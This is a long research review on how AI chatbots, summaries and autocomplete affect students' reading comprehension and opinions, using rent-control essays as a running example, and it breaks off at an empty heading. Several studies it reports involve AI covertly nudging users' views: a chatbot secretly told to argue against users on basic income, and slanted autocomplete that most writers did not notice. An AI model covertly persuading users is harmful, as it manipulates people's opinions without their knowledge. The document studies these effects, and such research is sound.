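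People can also lose track of where an idea came from. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment by Ward in which people answered questions using Google or Wikipedia and later had to say which answers they had looked up. The Google users made more mistakes and more often credited themselves with what they had found online. Ward attributes this to how seamless the search is. Chatbots are even more seamless, and a student who forgets that "it's really about supply" was the chatbot's idea has no reason to question where it came from.

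*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs that made users do more of the thinking. People who used the standard chatbot had a strong sense of understanding but the lowest measured learning. This matters for students' capacity to form their own opinions because they go back to a text when they feel they haven't understood it.

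### Deference

A reader may also accept an answer because a machine gave it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students using it missed the problem more often than students who had no aid.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. Before the final question, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers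 concluded that track record made no difference.

A student reading contested material rarely gets feedback on whether their interpretation is correct. For example, nobody will tell them the correct answer to whether a tenant's claim to stay outweighs a newcomer's claim to move in.

Deference can also make people less willing to leave a question undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's answers would nearly always be wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. When the advice appeared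 without anyone asking for it, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised the average confidence rating from 30 to 76 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones led people to consult the AI less and get more right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Someone halfway through an essay on rent control can reasonably be undecided, and a ready answer may make it harder to stay that way.

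Some researchers call the extreme case cognitive surrender, in which the AI's answer replaces the user's own judgement. Offloading, such as checking a sum on a calculator, can leave the user in charge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI on reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people with no AI, and consulting the AI made them more confident even when it was wrong.

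### Persuading oneself in writing

Many students read in order to write, and arguing for a view can make people believe it. In 1954 Janis and King assigned students views to defend and gave them outlines of the arguments. One student gave a talk from each outline while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the assigned view than the listeners' did. In a later experiment by Janis and King, improvising a talk changed opinions more than reading a script aloud.

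Arguing for a view can also bias what people remember. In *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, people read a story without a slant and then retold it with one. Their later memories leaned the same way as their retelling.

A chatbot's bullet points are much like Janis and King's outlines. A student who turns them into an essay in his own words has to find examples and answer objections, and may persuade himself to accept the chatbot's framing of the debate. A student who pastes in finished AI prose is more like the one who read from a script, and should be less affected. If so, the more conscientious student is more likely to change his mind, though he also gets practice in arguing. Experiments with biased autocomplete test a middle case, in which the AI suggests phrases as the person writes.

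### The case for an overview

All these worries depend on the student being able to interpret the essay reasonably well without help. Someone new to a subject may not manage an interpretation at all. Pichert and Anderson quote a passage about a procedure in which "you arrange things into different groups" and must not do too many at once. Readers who saw the title "Washing Clothes" learned and remembered much more than readers who didn't. Anderson and Pichert point out that this kind of context helps before a difficult passage but not after it, so students told to read first and get help later lose that benefit.

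The psychologist David Ausubel turned this idea into a teaching method. In Ausubel (1960), *The use of advance organizers in the learning and retention of meaningful verbal material*, students studied an article of about 2,500 words on metallurgy, which they knew little about. Some first read an "advance organiser", a short introduction to the general concepts they would need, while others read a different kind of background material. The organiser group scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test (d = 0.5).

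Students who can easily follow a contested reading may have more attention left to judge it. An organiser for the rent control essay might explain that disputes over price caps are usually about how sellers respond and whether to favour people who already have the good or people still looking for it. A student who has never paid rent could then notice that the author says little about people still looking, and object. Without the organiser, he might have agreed with her only because he could think of no objection. However, Ausubel's experiment measured learning, and did not test whether understanding a reading helps students disagree with it intelligently.

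An organiser also differs from a summary. It is more abstract than the lesson and connects the lesson to what the learner already knows, according to the teaching website Structural Learning. The organiser above gives the student questions to ask of the essay. The chatbot's five bullets summarise the essay's contents, which is what most students will get if they ask for "the key points".

The helpful and harmful effects may have the same cause. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* attributes the lingering influence of misleading headlines largely to the advance organiser effect. On this account, whatever comes first gives readers a structure for the rest, which helps or misleads them depending on how well it fits. Readers who already have a structure should need the help less and be harder to mislead. Pichert and Anderson describe an experiment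 in which students read an ambiguous passage about four friends who meet to "play". Most people take it to be about a card game, but music students were much more likely than physical education students to read it as a rehearsal. First-year students who are new to a topic are probably the easiest to help or mislead with an overview.

### Which effects would last

Anchoring, perspective and misleading headlines affect how someone reads a particular text. Another frame or a second reading could undo any resulting shift in opinion, although Keenan's result suggests that the chance to recover overlooked details may pass within days. A better summary, or a second one from another angle, should also help. These effects are no reason to expect the student to read next month's essay any worse.

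Self-persuasion could shift a student's opinion more durably, because he worked out the reasons himself. It also doesn't imply that he'll become less able to form opinions, since arguing a case is one of the abilities involved. He could balance the effect by writing a page for the other side.

Deference might reduce students' willingness to form their own opinions, or their capacity to do so. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study could still say "I don't know" but mostly chose not to, and people in Jones and colleagues' experiments became more discerning once they found out when the chatbot was wrong. This looks like a change in willingness, which incentives and feedback can partly reverse. But someone who defers on every reading also misses the practice of deciding for themselves.

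The prediction that students will lose the capacity to form their own opinions rests mainly on offloading, and overconfidence would make the loss worse by hiding their need to practise. None of these experiments followed students' reading over a term, so this is still only a prediction. If it is right, making the summary fairer would not help much, because a student who relies on a balanced summary instead of interpreting the reading himself gets no more practice than one who relies on a slanted summary. He also has less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

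## Do readers' opinions move towards the AI's framing?

In experiments, readers' opinions do move towards the AI's framing, usually by a small amount. The most direct evidence comes from three research teams that randomly assigned adults to see different AI text on disputed subjects, or no AI text, and then asked for their opinions. One team tested summaries on a search results page, another short histories of political events, and the third biased autocomplete.

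### A summary among the search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. A fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the results' headlines and snippets, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

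The summaries contained only information that was elsewhere on the page, so the study isolates the effect of emphasis framing. People who saw a summary of the benefits of raw milk could also see four results about its harms. They spent about as long on the page as people who saw no summary, so extra reading time doesn't explain the findings.

Participants then rated the practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise). Those who had seen a benefit summary rated it 0.38 of a point more favourably than those who had seen no summary, and those who had seen a harm summary rated it 0.40 of a point less favourably. Xu and colleagues also asked how likely participants were to do it themselves, for instance to drink raw milk, and what they thought of a related policy, such as restricting its sale. All the effects were in the direction of the summary:

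| Effect size (d) compared with no summary | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy view | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries influenced all three outcomes because their main test combined the benefit and harm summaries. On their own, the benefit summaries clearly changed only attitudes. The difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, so this doesn't show that harms persuade people better than benefits do.

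The policy results are the most relevant to contested readings. Someone can come to think worse of raw milk without wanting the state to ban its sale. Similarly, a student might accept a chatbot's account of how rent caps affect housing supply and still support the caps because he cares more about current tenants.

A summary's position on the page had a small effect on attitudes, as anchoring would predict. A harm summary lowered attitudes by 0.26 of a point more at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17), roughly doubling its effect. The difference for benefit summaries was smaller (d = 0.10) and could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Moving AI summaries further down the page would probably weaken their influence but not remove it.

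Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who said they knew little about the topic, while harm summaries influenced attitudes about equally whatever people knew. Summaries also had more influence on people who trusted AI more, though not on every outcome. Neither pattern shows cause and effect, because the researchers could not randomly assign knowledge or trust, and participants reported both after seeing the page. If these patterns hold for students, benefit summaries may influence them more because an assigned reading is often their introduction to its topic. Low trust in AI may reduce the influence of summaries, though, and few of the Australian philosophy students in Corbin and colleagues' survey said they trusted AI.

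### A default history and two slanted ones

The search summaries were one-sided because the researchers asked for them to be. A student who types "summarise this" hasn't asked for a slant, so a model's default output is a better guide to what he would get.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested default AI output on 1,912 American adults. Everyone read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 by the Third World Liberation Front, which campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

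Each participant read one of four versions, one from Wikipedia and three written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. All four versions were factually accurate.

After each event, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Participants who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47. Readers of the default AI version averaged 3.57 (d = 0.14), readers of the liberal version 3.67 (d = 0.28), and readers of the conservative version 3.36 (d = 0.13 in the conservative direction).

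Shu and colleagues overstate the default result when they describe it as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. The difference is a tenth of a point, and both averages lie about halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". Still, the default text had half the effect of a text that the researchers had deliberately slanted. GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way, even when it was not told to act as a historian.

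The experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which may not be neutral. If Wikipedia's articles on these two events lean slightly conservative, the default AI version could be the fairer one. The result shows that two accurate accounts of the same event can leave readers with different opinions, but it can't show which account is biased.

The default result is also fragile. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no significant effect on any group, although the liberal version moved all three by about 0.2 of a point. A smaller group needs a larger effect to reach significance, and even the whole sample, with about 480 readers per version, was only just large enough to detect an effect of 0.14. If the three groups were equally large, each had about 160 readers per version, and a real effect of 0.14 would reach significance in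 each group only about one time in four. It would therefore not be surprising to find no significant effect in any of the three groups, even if the effect were real.

The overall effect could also have arisen by chance. If slightly more liberals than conservatives happened to get the default version, its readers would have given more liberal answers even if it had changed nobody's mind. Comparing readers within each group removes that problem. Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data. It found moderate support for no effect in all three groups. This is some evidence against a default effect, but such analyses often allow for effects much larger than 0.14, which can lead them to favour zero even when a small effect is real. On this evidence, GPT-4o's default framing moved opinions slightly or not at all, while its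 liberal framing clearly moved them.

The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, whose answers moved by 0.17 points. For liberals, there was strong evidence of no effect in the Bayesian analysis. This may be because people accept a frame more readily when it fits what they already think, but that wouldn't explain why the liberal version moved conservatives. GPT-4o may also have written a less convincing conservative account because the instruction conflicted with its training. Kennedy and colleagues' results fit this second explanation, since GPT-5 was much better at producing recognisably left-leaning summaries than right-leaning ones.

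### Writing with a biased assistant

Earlier research had suggested that a biased writing assistant could affect people's reviews of films and restaurants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an assistant could also affect opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write about whether social media is good for society. In a survey afterwards, those who had written with suggestions from a one-sided model moved towards its side (d = 0.22 for the model favouring social media and 0.19 for the one opposing it).

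*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by members of the same team, with 2,582 people in total. In one, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 1,485 people write a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that were about 24 words long and always favoured testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose.

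People who wrote with the AI's autocomplete suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. A chatbot's bullet points look much more like that list than like autocomplete, so a student who reads five bullets and closes the chatbot should be less affected than one who writes an essay while the AI makes suggestions.

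Self-persuasion could explain the difference, since people who build on a suggestion are arguing its case in their own essay. But the autocomplete users also saw the AI's arguments repeatedly, each time when they were looking for something to say. The experiment can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of well-timed reading. About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions moved too. That is striking because they had probably started out further from the AI's position than the average participant. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them.

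The other experiment also measured participants' opinions some weeks before the writing task, so that each person's later answers could be compared with their earlier ones. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who wrote with the AI again moved towards its side, while those who wrote without it didn't change their opinions.

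Few participants noticed the AI's slant. About three-quarters of those who wrote with the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants whose views matched the model's noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose views didn't.

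### Warnings

The second autocomplete experiment also tested whether telling participants about the bias would help. Some learned before writing that the suggestions might be biased, and others learned immediately after writing that they had been. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, summed up the result as "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The warning resembled the notices that chatbots already carry, which tell users that the AI can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

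A more pointed warning worked better in DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. 2,144 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to talk them out of a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject. Beforehand, some read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. One version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Those who read the warning were harder to persuade.

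The two experiments differ in several ways. A chatbot that is plainly arguing gives people something to resist, whereas autocomplete feels like help with their own essay. People who get a warning that names a political side also learn which claims to doubt. But the chatbot in the second experiment was defending the economists' consensus and had been instructed to stay truthful, so the warning led people to resist arguments they would have done well to consider. Similarly, a student who dismisses a summary of the rent control essay because he thinks chatbots are left-wing avoids its influence but is no closer to judging the essay.

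### What an effect of this size means

The benefit summary's effect (d ≈ 0.25) would move someone from the middle of the no-summary group to about its 60th percentile. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the benefit summary would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary made no difference. GPT-4o's default histories (d = 0.14) would move the middle reader to about the 56th percentile, and its liberal histories (d = 0.28) to about the 61st.

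The gap is wider between people who receive opposite frames. In the search experiment, readers of benefit summaries and readers of harm summaries ended up 0.77 points apart, about half a standard deviation. The middle reader of a benefit summary scored higher than about 70% of those who read about harms. Two students who start with the same opinion could arrive in class about this far apart after giving a chatbot the same essay with differently worded requests.

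The benefit summary's average shift of 0.38 of a point could mean that every reader became slightly more favourable, or that one in eight moved by three points and the rest didn't move. The second pattern would be more worrying for those few readers, and a teacher would be more likely to notice it.

AI can have larger effects when it sets out to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared persuasive conversations with 200-word persuasive messages on British political issues. Their results imply that a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation by about 10. Of the persuasion strategies they tested in conversations, giving many facts and pieces of evidence worked best. A chatbot that explains an essay will also give many facts, although it is not usually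 trying to persuade. If its answers consistently lean to one side, a student who questions it about a reading might therefore move further than one who only reads its summary.

### From survey participants to students with a text

Nearly all of these participants were adults paid to take part online, with no reason to care about the topic after the survey ended. Students may be easier to influence because they often know less about the subject, or harder to influence because they have to discuss the reading in class and defend what they write about it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

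These studies also didn't have participants read a full text. Shu and colleagues' participants read either an AI-written history or a Wikipedia one, and nobody went on to a longer source. Williams-Ceci and colleagues assigned no text at all. The results therefore apply best to students who read only the summary. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing students who read further, because their participants could see both sides in the search results. The summary still shifted their opinions, but a dozen headlines and snippets are much easier to ignore than a twenty-page essay, and participants couldn't click through to read more. A full text may well outweigh a summary, as customer reviews did for Wang and colleagues' online shoppers.

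Most of the texts had a slant because researchers had asked for one. The only exception, GPT-4o's default history, had one of the smallest effects. Ordinary summaries may even be less slanted than the texts they summarise. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares 13,777 articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets with summaries of each by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Overall, the summaries were less politically biased and less negative in tone than the articles.

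A toned-down summary is an improvement for someone who wants to know what happened in the news, but it can distort one author's case for rent control. A student who reads it may find the case less convincing than the original, or may find it more reasonable and agree. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would give some students the essay, some the ordinary summary and some both, and then ask all of them what they think about rent control.

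### Do small shifts add up?

A student's opinion might shift only slightly after one summary, but he could read hundreds of them over a degree. If every summary pushed him the same way, the total shift might be large. For that to happen, each shift would have to last until the next one, which would have to add to it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited American voters to use a chatbot they had built. In the third week, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. The chatbot gave some participants a balanced account of social media's pros and cons and gave others a more positive one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original effect. An assigned task with a quietly slanted chatbot is quite similar to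 what a student does with a reading, so this may be the best available estimate of how long such a shift lasts.

The effects of persuasive conversations fade at a broadly similar rate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer follow-up. Participants moved by an average of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after talking with the AI. When 2,782 of the people in these experiments rated the issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect was down to 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

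Changes in moral views can also last for at least a couple of weeks after the conversation. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used one chatbot that favoured following moral rules and another that favoured whatever has the best consequences. It reports that both influenced people's moral leanings and that the influence was still there two weeks later, although the effect of the rule-following chatbot had partly faded. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes were still present after 14 to 16 days. Its participants were 22.6 years old on average, close to the age of many students, but only 47 completed the follow-up.

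Shifts that last for weeks could overlap. Suppose a student meets the same slant on the same topic every three weeks, each encounter moves him by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of the accumulated shift survives until the next encounter. After many encounters, the total approaches

0.168 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.168 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.42

This is two and a half times the effect of one encounter, and enough to move a reader from the middle to about the 66th percentile. On these assumptions, small shifts add up, but the total levels off because the student forgets some of the earlier influence between readings. The total could be lower, since the tenth summary to make the same point would probably have less effect than the first. It could also be higher if some of each shift never fades, as the ten-month results suggest.

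Velez and colleagues tested repeated exposure directly. They took 3,160 people who had used a chatbot normally for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different versions of it for another eight. One version was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Two other groups used the normal chatbot, and one of these finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

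Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation (0.36). If the effects of the covert arguments had accumulated, the gap between the groups should have grown from week to week, but seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who were supposed to hear its arguments never did. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among those who did get the message. Velez and colleagues also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would have to raise the subject. The third of people with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet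 their opinions moved no further.

Timing seems to have mattered more than quantity. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of getting the message was 0.14. Among those with an opening within a week, it was 0.087. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a passing remark having a brief effect. The remarks were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

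Users of the covert version were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Most autocomplete users did not notice a much heavier slant, perhaps because they saw it for only a few minutes and had nothing to compare it with.

This is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into conversations about something else, but less so about assigned readings. A student who asks for a summary of the rent control essay is certain to get a frame, and the whole answer will be about the essay. His situation is more like the social media task, which had five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. But he is unlikely to be assigned an essay on rent control every three weeks. The following week's reading may be about drug policy, and a shift in his view of landlords will not determine his view of that.

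A student's opinions would keep moving in one direction only if the summaries shared a slant across topics. That slant might be a general political lean, like the one Shu and colleagues found in GPT-4o's histories, or a habit of treating moral disputes as questions about costs. The eight-week experiment covered only one policy, so it could not detect whether shifts in opinion build up across topics. Testing that would take a term of varied readings, with the same slant in every summary, and a final question on a topic that none of the readings had covered.

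## Do students understand and interpret a text less well with AI help?

A student who has misunderstood an argument cannot evaluate it. If the student with the rent control essay thinks the author's argument is about housing supply, he may believe he can refute her by pointing out that some landlords sell their properties, a point she spends four pages conceding. She argues that caps let tenants stay where they have built their lives, and he can't accept or reject that argument until he knows she is making it.

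In some experiments, people who used AI remembered and understood less than comparison groups, and in others they remembered and understood more.

Reading researchers distinguish between knowing what a text states and building a fuller picture of what it describes, by connecting its parts to one another and to what the reader already knows. A pupil may know that the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba without being able to explain why this alarmed the United States. Interpreting a text involves deciding what it means or which part matters most, and good readers can differ about that. Interpretation is the most important of these abilities for contested readings, but researchers have tested it least.

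### What students ask the AI to do

Fu, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support*, collected the prompts that 15 American undergraduates typed into chatbots over eight weeks of assigned reading. The course was an introduction to AI, and its readings covered subjects such as AI companions and the future of work, so some of the material was contested. For each reading, students could hand in either a reflection of 200 to 500 words or the log of a chat with at least three prompts, and everyone chose the chat.

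Students asked for help with comprehension in 59.6% of the prompts that the researchers could classify, mostly by requesting a summary or an explanation. In another 29.8%, they asked for reasoning, such as what an argument assumed or how an idea would apply elsewhere. They evaluated the reading in only 41 of the 838 prompts, about 5%, for example by asking whether a claim was true. In one of these, a student set out an author's argument that AI should be treated like a person and asked the chatbot to criticise it.

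These categories describe what students asked for, which may differ from the thinking they did. "What assumptions are being made here?" counts as a reasoning prompt, but it leaves the reasoning to the chatbot. The student who set out the author's argument first had to understand it, or believe that he did.

Students usually began with comprehension (90% of first prompts), but by the third prompt they asked for reasoning more often than comprehension (49% to 36%). 72% of chats stopped at exactly three prompts, and Fu and colleagues conclude that students tended to leave just as they were reaching deeper questions. The three-prompt minimum could also have produced this pattern, since a student who already has a summary but must write two more prompts has to ask for something else. In longer chats, students drifted back to comprehension, often by asking for a final list of key points, so a higher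 minimum might not have led to deeper reading.

Some students treated the AI's answers as the main text and consulted the assigned reading only occasionally. They asked whether an article mentioned a particular topic without having read it, or asked about unfamiliar words from the AI's summary. Reading this way makes it easy to miss whatever they didn't think to ask about. A student who asks only whether the rent control essay discusses housing supply may never find out that it also discusses tenants' weak bargaining position.

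One student wrote that the AI helped with what an article was about, but "not enough to form my own opinion about it", so the student went back and read parts of the original.

Fifteen students on one course can't show how common these habits are. The researchers excluded three others who typed only very short, generic prompts or pasted the same ones every week, so the full class was probably less engaged than the figures suggest. Without a comparison group, the study also can't show that AI caused the shallow reading. Students with no chatbot also skim, search for keywords and stop when they have enough to say in class.

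### Evidence that AI help has a cost

In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues ran an experiment with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools, and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, everyone used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. For the other, about half only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later they sat an unannounced test.

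Pupils did better on passages they had taken notes on than on those they had studied with the chatbot alone. On questions that required them to connect ideas or infer something unstated, they averaged 4.9 out of 12 after taking notes and 4.0 after using the chatbot alone (d = 0.38). On questions about what the passage stated, they averaged 10.8 and 8.8 out of 20 (d = 0.44). When pupils combined the chatbot with notes, they scored only slightly higher than with the chatbot alone (d = 0.14 and 0.13), and they recalled no more without prompting.

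Copying may explain why the combination helped so little, because pupils who copied the chatbot's answers did little note-taking themselves. About a quarter of the pupils who had both tools wrote notes that shared more than 70% of their three-word sequences with the chatbot's answers. The pupils were also poor judges of what had helped them, rating the chatbot as more helpful than notes for understanding the text. They questioned the AI's trustworthiness in only six of their 4,929 prompts.

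The test may not have measured one benefit of the chatbot. Many pupils used it to go beyond the passage, and one asked why America was afraid of communism. The answer would earn no marks on a test of the passage, but it would help a pupil judge whether the American response to the missiles was reasonable.

The experiment had no group that only read the passages. Note-taking is a well-tested study method, so the chatbot group's worse results than the note-takers' don't show that the chatbot did any harm. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), a master's thesis, comes closer to that comparison. Participants read passages about the natural and social sciences, then either re-read them or reviewed a study guide written by ChatGPT. The guides improved memory and comprehension no more than re-reading did, although participants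 enjoyed the guides more.

Klopukh tested a study guide, not a chatbot, and her participants had all read the text before they saw the guide. Still, her result suggests that the English pupils mainly missed out on the benefits of taking notes. They may have learned about as much from the chatbot as they would have from reading the passage twice.

In the largest study of this kind, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it. According to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, the topics included gardening, health and avoiding scams. People who used AI summaries learned faster but felt that their knowledge was shallower. Their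 advice was shorter and less original, with fewer concrete facts, and other people were less likely to want to follow it.

Melumad and Yun found that people learned less deeply from an AI summary than from a page of links, even when both contained the same core facts. They attribute this to the work a summary removes, which is choosing which links to open, deciding what matters in each and fitting the pieces together. People still reported shallower knowledge when links were added to the summary.

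A student reading an assigned essay loses less of this work to AI, because a teacher has already chosen the source. But he still has to find the main claim, separate it from the concessions and work out how the sections support it, and a summary does all of that for him. The advice-writing task is also a better guide to opinions than a quiz, because a student needs reasons he can put into words to have his own view of rent control, and the people who learned from AI summaries had less to say. But advice about gardening mostly depends on knowing what works, and the experiments didn't test whether people who learn from summaries are worse at weighing one value against another.

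### Evidence that it helps

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI improved learning in a supervised experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a small American college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received an introductory reading and could search the web. A randomly chosen group could also use AI, and about two-thirds of that group used the ChatGPT account provided, which ran GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

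| Unaided result | Without AI access | Gain from AI access | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% correct | 7.2 percentage points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | 3.9 percentage points | 0.21 |
| Essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.3 points | 0.24 |

The gains are modest. Access to AI raised scores on the ten-question second test by about 0.4 of a question. Neither of the later gains quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 for the test and 0.08 for the essay).

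Another weakness of the first-day result is that students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during that test, for instance by looking at outside material. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted to this, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain a week later is better evidence of learning, though it is less certain statistically. It is also consistent with the average gain of 0.19 on unaided tests that they calculate across 14 other randomised experiments on AI and learning, in subjects such as maths, coding and medicine.

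AI may have helped by freeing up time for the material. Both groups worked for about equally long, but students with AI access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. In the chat logs, they most often asked the AI to explain a concept.

The benefits seemed to depend on how students used AI. Contractor and Reyes divided the users into those who worked with it (61%), those who had it do the work for them (9%) and those who did both (27%). In the first session, the group that had AI do the work submitted essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When they wrote on their own a week later, they scored slightly below the students without AI. The students who had worked with AI kept most of their advantage on the tests.

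This is a striking reversal, but only about 70 students used the account, so the group that had AI do the work contained about six people. They also chose to use it that way, and students who hand over an essay may be less interested in the topic to begin with. Better evidence comes from six experiments, reviewed in the same paper, that randomly steered some learners away from having the AI do the work. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests. (Some of these experiments used tools that make students think before they see an answer.)

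Like contested readings, the essay questions called for more than reciting facts. One asked students to compare the technical, economic and political barriers to carbon capture and argue for which was the most serious. A week later, students who had had AI access made better use of evidence and examples in their essays (d = 0.35), which is useful for defending an opinion. But the graders scored how well students argued, so the scores don't show whether students had accepted ChatGPT's ranking of the barriers.

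Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, tested people who read only an AI summary. In their first experiment, 193 American adults read about the Seattle General Strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post adapted from one by experts at the University of Washington. Those who read the AI summary answered more factual questions correctly. A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, added the student protests of 1968 and replaced the blog post with Wikipedia. The AI summaries again led to better recall.

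Knowing that AI had written the summary didn't change how much readers remembered. A teacher who requires labels on AI summaries therefore probably won't make them less useful for learning facts.

However, the AI summaries had an unfair advantage. In the first experiment, ChatGPT was given the five test questions and their answers and told to cover them. The blog post also contained the answers, but it wasn't written around the test. The experiment shows that AI can write text that conveys chosen facts clearly. That is useful to a teacher who knows what students need to remember, but a student who asks for "the key points" leaves the choice of facts to the model.

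AI summaries improved recall even when the researchers had given them a political slant. The second experiment used the same two events as the opinion study by Shu and colleagues. The two papers also have the same four authors and about the same number of participants, so they probably describe the same people. If so, those who read the liberal version remembered more facts than Wikipedia readers did and also gave more liberal opinions. A teacher who tested only their knowledge of the strike would have missed the summary's influence on their opinions.

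### The nearest test of interpretation

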